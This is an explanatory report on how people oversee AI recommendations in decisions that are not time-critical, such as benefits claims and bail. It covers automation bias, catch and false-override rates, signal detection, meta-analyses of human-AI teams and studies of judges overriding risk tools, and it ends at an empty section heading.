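# Human oversight of AI decisions that are not time-critical: how transparency and usability affect it

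## What it means to oversee an AI decision that can wait

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene, to reduce the harm it may cause. It often takes the form of a review, in which the system recommends a decision and a person confirms or changes the recommendation before it takes effect. In a benefits office, for example, an AI system recommends granting or refusing each application, and an official has several days to confirm or change the recommendation. The official is the reviewer, and a decision to change the recommendation is an override.

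The benefits decision is deliberative, meaning that it leaves hours or days to look at evidence, consult others and reconsider. The person behind the wheel of a self-driving car has only seconds to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over while the car keeps moving. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, describes how much a person loses by taking over without preparation. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in at once can act only on minimum information.

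The official can take that half hour, and the next day too if she needs it. She can write to an employer for a missing payslip, ask a colleague who knows the disability rules, or hold the case until a medical report arrives. If the decision later turns out to be wrong, the office can reverse it, but a family refused by mistake lives without the money until somebody notices.

Extra time does much less to reduce the influence of a recommendation the overseer has already seen. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a judge who sees a computed risk of reoffending alongside the facts of the case. A high score acts as an anchor, so the judge becomes more likely to rate the defendant as dangerous and attends selectively to the facts that agree with the score. This can happen without a deadline. An official who has seen a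 recommendation to refuse an application may have a week to spare and still read the whole file as if the applicant ought to be refused.

### Monitoring, intervening and being able to do either

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in a way that covers both the car and the benefits office. Under this definition, one or more people must monitor the operation and output of an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. An organisation has to assign the role explicitly and train people for it. Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so signing every file is not effective unless it makes harm to applicants less likely or less severe.

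They treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. This can fail at several points. The cue may never reach the official, as when the payslip that contradicts the AI's income figure sits in another department's database. She may have the payslip in front of her and not notice the discrepancy, or notice it and take it for a rounding difference. To intervene, the official needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a remedy that works without taking too much time or effort.

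Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, an official can stop or change an individual recommendation before it does harm, even if the decision takes a week. Systemic oversight looks at how the system behaves over time. An analyst who compares several months of recommendations might find that the AI has begun to refuse part-time workers too often, a pattern no official could see from her own cases, and have the developers retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces the office's contractual and regulatory obligations, which in the European Union include a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Information should pass between the layers, so that an official who keeps correcting the same mistake reports it to someone who can fix the cause. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, writing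 down who did what revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread unclearly between them.

Oversight can be effective at three levels, each harder to reach than the last. For handover, a person only has to take over where the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the system cannot process a foreign pension statement and passes the file on. For error detection, the official must find the wrong recommendations among those that show no sign of trouble. For synergy, she must also accept the right ones, and do both well enough that she and the system together decide better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Whether an office can expect it depends on how many errors the official corrects and how many she introduces.

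Sterz and colleagues hold that a person overseeing an AI decision is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. First, she needs causal power, so her override has to change what happens to the applicant. A button that sends the case to a queue nobody reads gives her only a pseudo-option. Second, she needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would avert it. Third, she needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or very dull work can take away. Fourth, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to reduce the risk. The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the office never gave the official access to the payslips, then, it cannot fairly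 blame her for the errors that a payslip would have exposed.

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. Having a week per case largely removes that obstacle, but it doesn't change the overseer's intentions. An official whose manager counts closed cases still has two conflicting jobs, and one who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful recommendation stand because she fears she cannot justify changing it.

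### Relying too much, too little and appropriately

Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over other evidence, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the AI counts a one-off back payment as monthly income and recommends refusal, and the official confirms the refusal even though the bank statement in the file shows the mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the office's system, which marks doubtful documents in red, fails to mark an expired medical certificate and the official overlooks it.

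Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, usually after the system has performed well. An official who has seen no bad recommendations for months and has stopped opening the attachments is complacent, even in a week when every recommendation is right.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe particular cases. The official over-relies when she accepts a wrong refusal, and under-relies when she rejects a correct recommendation to grant, perhaps because the applicant reminds her of a fraud case from last year. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when it is wrong. In this example, she would confirm the sound grant and overturn the refusal that rests on the misread back payment.

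The terms overlap, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Parasuraman and Riley, in a survey of how people use automation, classed over-reliance as misuse that can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The outcome is still worth separating from its cause, because an official can read a file carefully and accept a wrong recommendation when nothing in the file contradicts it. More vigilance would not have helped her in that case, but a phone call to the employer might have.

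### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and usability

Much of the effort to improve review goes into what the office shows its officials and how. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including its data, accuracy, limits and reasons. The office provides some transparency when it tells officials that the system learned from past decisions and does badly with self-employed applicants. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output. A points table that an official can add up by hand is more interpretable than a large neural network. An explanation is a statement or display that accompanies a single output and shows why the model produced it, such as a line attributing a refusal to savings above the limit. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can do their task with a system. In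 the office, it depends partly on how many screens an official must go through to get from the recommendation to the payslip.

The use of these terms also varies. Sterz and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for inputs and outputs in a form people can understand, and use "understandability" for methods that show how the system works.

A system can have any one of these properties and lack the others. The office might publish full documentation for a model nobody can follow, or attach a clear explanation to every refusal but put the evidence five screens down. Gaube and colleagues regard transparency, explainability and the communication of uncertainty as possible prerequisites of effective oversight, but hold that the first two do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. The four conditions suggest one reason. Information about the system can improve the official's epistemic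 access, but it does not give her the authority to act or the wish to use it. Usability also affects her practical power, since an override that takes one click is easier to use than one that requires a twelve-field form.

### From control rooms to machine learning

Concern about this kind of work is older than machine learning. Bainbridge wrote about operators left to monitor automatic plant, and saw an irony in their position: the plant was automated because automatic control did the job better than the operator, who now had to check that it was doing the job properly. The computer considers more factors, by more exact criteria and faster, so the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the two differ.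 Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reported that in a simulated flight task, people without a computerised decision aid outperformed people with a very but not perfectly reliable one. Writers on machine learning now call the difficulty the control problem, meaning that the more reliable a system becomes, the harder its supervisor finds it to stay alert to the failures that remain. The danger lies with systems that are neither so obviously poor that people stay watchful nor so nearly perfect that it hardly matters if they stop watching, and a reasonably good benefits system is likely to be one of these.

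Having more time resolves part of Bainbridge's objection, because an official can retrace a decision if the system reached it by steps she can follow. Bainbridge had already argued that where a person must monitor the details, the computer should use methods and criteria the person can follow, even if they are not the most efficient. More time does not settle whose answer should prevail, or ensure that people who are made to look at something pay attention to it. Plants made operators keep a log so that they would look at the dials, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Officials may likewise tick a compulsory "I have read the file" box without absorbing its contents.

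Skitka's *Automation*, a research report to NASA, describes an experiment like the 1999 one. In the NASA experiment, an automated monitor improved performance overall but led to a kind of error that hardly occurred without it. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response. Some students had the monitor, which announced events and recommended actions. It gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions, the monitor recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that those instruments were always accurate. Over all 100 events, students with the monitor still did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84.

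The students who followed bad advice might have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or they might never have looked. Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine a cockpit where a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed the other engine failing. Each student made 18 choices and was told each time how reliable both sources were. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, and the students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the earlier errors came from a failure to check. This is fairly encouraging for an office whose officials have time to check, but some students consistently leaned towards one source, and benefits files don't give a percentage reliability for each piece of evidence.

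Consultation looks less promising, because in another of Skitka's flight experiments, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. A "Verify" prompt beside each directive made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omissions unchanged. The participants were students sharing a fast task, however. An official who asks a specialist a specific question may well benefit more from a second person.

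The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. An office creates the first of these conditions when it requires one click to confirm a suggestion but a written justification to override it.

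Bengio and colleagues discuss several remedies, including giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs, making them think slowly before answering, and running "reliance drills" to test for over-reliance. They add that how useful these measures are depends heavily on context. People often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so a rule that makes the official work through each case unaided removes some of the convenience the office wanted and gives her a strong incentive to get round the rule.

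## Working out whether a reviewer can improve the decisions

Before assigning officials to check an AI system's recommendations, a benefits office can estimate whether their checking will lead to more right decisions. It needs the AI's accuracy (a), the share of its recommendations that are right, and two rates for the official. Her catch rate (c) is the share of wrong recommendations she corrects. Her false-override rate (f) is the share of right recommendations she changes to wrong ones. The office can measure c and f by testing officials on cases where it knows the answer.

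### The accuracy of the AI and the reviewer together

A decision comes out right if the AI was right and the official left its recommendation alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of all cases. It also comes out right if the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)c of all cases. The accuracy of the AI plus the reviewer is therefore

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, a, leaves (1 − a)c − af, the errors she removes minus the errors she adds. Review improves accuracy only if this is positive, which means that

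c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is right. It is 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time and 49 when it is right 98% of the time.

Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims and the AI is right about 900 of them. An official with c = 0.4 corrects 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations. If f = 0.05, she also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones, so the office makes 895 right decisions, five fewer than if it had adopted every recommendation unread. If f = 0.02, she wrongly overrides only 18, and the office makes 922 right decisions. The false-override rate matters so much because the AI makes nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

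Suppose the office buys a system that is right 98% of the time and keeps the better official, with c = 0.4 and f = 0.02. She corrects 8 of the 20 errors and spoils about 20 of the 980 right recommendations. The office gets about 968 right decisions, which is more than before but 12 fewer than the new system would have got alone. She would improve on the system only if f were below about 0.8%. This calculation favours her, because it assumes that she stays as watchful when there are 20 errors to find as she was when there were 100.

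The same calculation can start from the overrides. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that overrule a vote among AI answers, but its formula also applies to human reviewers. The change in accuracy equals the override rate multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that correct a wrong answer and the share that spoil a right one. In the first example, the official overrides 85 recommendations. Of these overrides, 47% correct an error and 53% introduce one, so accuracy falls by half a percentage point. When the only options are to grant or refuse, review improves accuracy if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. When the decision is an amount of money, some overrides replace one wrong figure with another, which takes up the official's time without changing accuracy.

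A high override rate is therefore not a sign of good review. The official who overrides 58 recommendations brings the total to 922, while the one who overrides more brings it down to 895.

The catch rate also combines two steps, since an official has to notice an error and then correct it. An official who notices 60 of the 100 errors and corrects two-thirds of them has c = 0.4. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in the main US food assistance programme and varies the two steps separately. In the simulation, AI flags likely payment errors, people try to correct them, and ordinary review covers the unflagged cases. With the AI finding the same number of errors, 27 jurisdictions reached the target at a higher rate of successful correction and 24 at a lower rate. Failed corrections still used up review time, and they were final because flagged cases got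 no second review.

### When one kind of error does more harm

Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. The office may consider a wrongful refusal worse, since it can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful grant costs public money that the office can sometimes recover. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 300 of the 1,000 claims and granting 700, and the official with 895 right decisions makes her 85 overrides as follows.

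| AI's recommendation | Right | Wrong | Wrong ones she corrects | Right ones she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (300 claims) | 240 | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| Grant (700 claims) | 660 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Without her there would be 60 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful grants. With her there are 30 wrongful refusals and 75 wrongful grants. If the office regards a wrongful refusal as three times as harmful as a wrongful grant, the total harm falls from 220 units to 165, even though the decisions are slightly less accurate. In this example, her work reduces total harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

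The break-even ratio changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The office multiplies a/(1 − a) by the harm of the error the reviewer might add, divided by the harm of the error she might remove. For refusals, a/(1 − a) is 240/60, or 4, and the harm ratio is one third, so the threshold falls to 1.3. Her ratio of c to f on refusals is 3.5, which is too low to improve accuracy but easily high enough to reduce harm. For grants, the threshold rises from 16.5 to 49.5 and her ratio is only 16.5, so her review would increase harm. The office would do better still if it sent her only the refusals, which would bring the harm down to 155 units and give her 700 fewer files to review.

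The reviewer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should check an item that software has read from a document. Checking pays only if the probability that the item is correct is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance of an error remaining after the check, k is the cost of the check and L is the loss from an error. If r is 0.05, a check costs €40 and an error costs €400, checking pays for items with less than an 85% chance of being correct. If an error costs €4,000, the limit rises to 94%. The rule treats r as fixed. That is doubtful for an official who relies on the system's recommendation, because she will leave more errors uncorrected where the system makes more of them.

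The office has to decide how much worse it is to refuse someone wrongly, because it can't derive the figure of three, or the €4,000, from the data. It should decide openly and before it looks at the results, since the choice can determine whether the review counts as a success or a failure.

### Telling wrong recommendations from right ones

The In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a medical system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors replaced every output with their own diagnosis, accuracy would drop to 80%. They can improve on the system only if they override it mostly where it is wrong. But since they are less accurate than the system, it is not obvious how they would recognise those cases.

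Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this problem with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. They distinguish the overseer's sensitivity from her response bias. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error on given evidence, which amounts to her threshold for intervening.

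Suppose the payslip contradicts the AI's income figure in 30 of the 100 files with wrong recommendations and in 9 of the 900 with right ones. If the official overrides on that evidence alone, c is 0.30, f is 0.01 and the office gets 921 right decisions. Suppose a further 20 files with wrong recommendations and 90 with right ones contain a form with crossed-out figures. If she lowers her threshold and overrides on this evidence as well, c rises to 0.50 but f rises to 0.11, and the number of right decisions falls to 851. Signs of trouble appear in both groups of files, so lowering the threshold to catch more errors also makes her override more right recommendations.

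The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, the distance between the two groups' average strength of evidence, in standard deviations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people who take a memory test for faces, each with a d′ of 2.0. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other says "old" more readily, and so recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones. If these were catch rates and false-override rates in the benefits office, with the AI right 90% of the time, the first person would lower the number of right decisions from 900 to 840, and the second would lower it to 548. A stricter person with the same d′ could have a catch rate of 50% and a false-override rate of about 2%, which would raise the number to about 930. Two of the three would therefore make the decisions worse, even though all three are equally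 good at telling right from wrong if the evidence follows the bell curves that the calculation assumes.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold for overriding the AI depends on how common the thing to be detected is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. With equal costs and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the official should override only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. The contradictory payslip meets this threshold because it appears with 30% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones, but the crossed-out figures, at 20% and 10%, fall short. This is the same 9 as before, but here each piece of evidence has to meet it. The ratio c/f is an average over all her overrides, so it can stay above 9 even when the weakest of them make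 the decisions worse.

The official also needs more than one threshold for overturning a decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who works with a system that either raises an alert or stays silent. The best policy in that model is to use one threshold after an alert and another after silence. The official should likewise need less evidence to overturn a refusal than to overturn a grant, because the refusals are wrong more often and do more harm when they are wrong.

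In a deliberative decision, the reviewer can ring the employer before deciding whether to override because of the crossed-out figures. The call gives her strong evidence in place of weak evidence. This increases her sensitivity, which is the only way to raise c without raising f.

Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If officials disagree about whether it is unfair to treat a part-time worker's irregular pay as undeclared income, the office has no agreed set of wrong recommendations and can't calculate a catch rate.

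### Two standards of success

Suppose the office's officials would decide 850 of the 1,000 claims correctly without AI. The review that produces 895 correct decisions is then better than the officials working without AI, but worse than the AI alone. Whether it counts as a success depends on the standard. The stricter standard, called complementarity, is to do better than both the AI alone and the unaided person. The weaker standard is to do at least as well as the unaided person.

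An office that could legally let the system decide alone should apply the stricter standard, since it would otherwise be paying officials to make the decisions worse. An office that must keep a person in charge has to check whether AI advice helps that person, but it can still use the gap between 895 and 900 to see how much accuracy it loses by meeting that requirement.

AI advice does not always meet even the lower standard. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also had an overview of how to prompt it. The two groups with GPT-4 finished sooner, in 26 to 31 minutes instead of 38.

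*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result on a task closer to the benefits office's work. A court can enter a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, and someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the requirements. An AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy on these requirements by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each one by over 25%.

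### What experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both standards to 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74).

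The losses arose in decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A benefits review is a decision task. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, as the official does.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right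 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

Since the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, the break-even ratio was 2.7 in both. By the accuracy formula, the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while the people looking for fake reviews must have changed at least 5% of its answers from right to wrong, as a share of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the signal-detection account, because knowing more about birds makes a person more sensitive to mistakes about them.

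The average does not predict the result in a particular office. Of the variation among the results, 97.7% came from something other than sampling error, and the known differences between the experiments explained only part of that. The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger gains over people alone, which is a possible sign of publication bias. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now old.

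The same researchers have since studied newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Still, the two sets of studies hardly overlap, so outdated technology is unlikely to explain the 2024 result. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

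If AI systems continue to improve faster than the people who review them, more offices will face the situation seen in the hotel-review task. Dividing the work between people and AI may help. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where they did this, for instance by taking different subtasks, but the comparison was exploratory and does not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. In the benefits office, the AI might calculate income while the official judges whether a medical report supports the claim.

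### Whether the reviewers could learn

The people in these experiments had little chance to become familiar with the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical participant attended one session, did 30 trials with no practice beforehand and was never told which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this kind of feedback.

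The human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when there was none (g = −0.17). Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its outputs. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11), while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (g = 0.30), though its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). When the AI gave no explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

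A plausible reading is that explanations help people who can find out when such explanations accompany wrong answers, and that otherwise they mainly make the advice more persuasive. But only 24 effect sizes came from tests that combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback, so the papers that provided feedback may have differed in other ways. The journal version, published in September 2026, has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

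A benefits office would also struggle to supply the feedback. Berger and colleagues note that feedback has to be accurate and timely for people to learn from it. The official hears about a wrongful refusal months later if the applicant appeals, and may never hear if the applicant gives up. She learns even less about wrongful grants. To help its officials learn, the office would have to investigate a sample of closed cases and tell the officials what it found.

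### Reasons for review other than accuracy

An office may want a person in the process even if she does not raise the share of correct decisions. In the preprint of their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. This reason still concerns outcomes, and the office can test it by counting those errors separately. The office may also want a person for the sake of accountability, contestability and legitimacy, which concern how it treats applicants as well as what it decides.

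Accountability means somebody has to answer for the decision. A named official can explain a refusal to the applicant and to a court, but if she had no real power to decide otherwise, her signature protects the managers who chose the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns against using a person in this way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

Contestability is the applicant's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. It is a strong reason to have people hear appeals, since they may learn facts that were never in the file, but a weaker reason to have an official check every recommendation beforehand. Such a check could protect applicants who would never appeal, but only if the official catches the errors in their files, so this argument still depends on c and f.

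On legitimacy, In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI decisions when a person took part. They expect a person to consider individual circumstances and to be open to persuasion. These attitudes may change as people get used to AI. A more serious problem is that people are reassured whether or not the official corrects anything, so a review that does nothing can make them trust a system more than they should.

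Some applicants may still feel that a person should read their file before the state refuses them, whatever the effect on accuracy. An office can reasonably agree, but it should be prepared to tell the public that review by the first official in this section means five fewer right decisions in every 1,000.

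## What overrides add and distort in courts, child protection and schools

Reviewers often override an AI recommendation because of information the system never received. A benefits official may know that a local employer always issues payslips a month late, so a missing payslip means nothing. She may also have spent the morning on a fraudulent claim from the applicant's street. The office's statistics don't distinguish an override based on the employer's habits, which is probably right, from one based on the morning's fraud, which is probably worthless.

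Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk assessment in criminal courts and separate three influences on judges. The first is recorded data, such as age and criminal history, which algorithms also use to make predictions. The second is what economists call private information, meaning facts that the judge has but nobody recorded, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The third is noise, which includes the effects of tiredness and striking but uninformative cues such as a defendant's demeanour.

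A judge could also beat an algorithm by making better use of the recorded data, but this seems to be rare. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. A model trained to imitate their decisions did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency. If a reviewer improves on a model, the most likely reason is therefore private information.

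### Bail judges who could overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for characteristics such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new criminal activity. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

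The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, so no other legitimate aim could explain an override. The judges also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges saw.

Angelova and colleagues could not see what a detained defendant would have done if released, and they deal with this in two steps. First, they compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they ask how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm's designers does as well as the algorithm, while one who picks the wrong people to release does worse.

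The second step is to estimate how the algorithm's 85% would have behaved, since the judge detained some of them. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if every defendant went free. They did the same for defendants below each score cutoff to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates. The random assignment matters a great deal because, if the researchers had instead assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in detention, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

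An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The journal version of the paper also reports that 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

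The judges who did better overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, had similar experience and used the recorded data in almost the same way. To test whether they also used other information, the researchers trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges had lower misconduct rates than the model of their own decisions, which suggests their private information helped. The weaker judges had higher rates than the model of theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded data did harm.

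The weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

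These comparisons are only suggestive, because the estimates are too noisy to rate individual judges reliably. But the differences were not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise. Judges with a previous career in law enforcement did worse, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance.

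Public pressure did not improve the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Recommendations may also change how much blame a judge risks. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A judge who follows advice to release somebody can point to that advice if the person reoffends, so an override rate may reflect fear of blame as well as opinions about defendants.

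### A randomised trial with one judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of another risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the trial randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The trial, led by Kosuke Imai and Jim Greiner, covered 30 months of hearings before a single judge (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

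The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it. Showing the judge the recommendation reduced this to about 24%. According to the 2024 preprint, the judge granted a signature bond in 48% of the cases where the tool recommended cash bail, but demanded cash bail in only 11% of the cases where it recommended a signature bond. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city likewise rejected harsh advice about half the time and lenient advice much less often.

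The trial also has a problem of unseen outcomes, because nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves this for the comparison between the judge with and without recommendations, because it makes the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond about the same in both sets of cases. Suppose this is 750 people out of every 1,000, and the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of those 750 without the tool and 620 with it. Then 150 people face cash bail needlessly without the tool and 130 with it. The difference would still be 20 if the 750 were some other number, so the researchers can measure the tool's effect without knowing that number.

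The tool never decided any cases alone, so its error rate can only be calculated as a range. Where the judge and the tool agreed, they made the same errors. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the person's later conduct shows which of them was right. The uncertainty comes from the 7–9% of all cases in which the judge required cash bail against the tool's advice. The two ends of the range assume the best and the worst about how these people would have behaved on a signature bond.

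The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone is preferable to the tool alone if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that is far behind current models, also did worse than the judge. All these results come from interim data. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant effect on accuracy for either sex.

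Most judges did worse than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study, while the Wisconsin judge did better than the tool. This may partly be because the studies use different standards of comparison. The Wisconsin analysis penalizes harsh recommendations, so a tool that ranks people well but recommends cash bail too readily scores badly. Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by holding the release rate constant. A judge who softens harsh recommendations can improve on a tool like the one in Wisconsin without any private information, and the court might get much of the same improvement by changing the tool's threshold. The Wisconsin judge may also be one of the better judges.

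Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the wider literature and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. But most of the tools in use are simple statistical scores, and judges may respond differently to a system that writes a fluent assessment of the whole file.

### Call workers who were shown wrong scores

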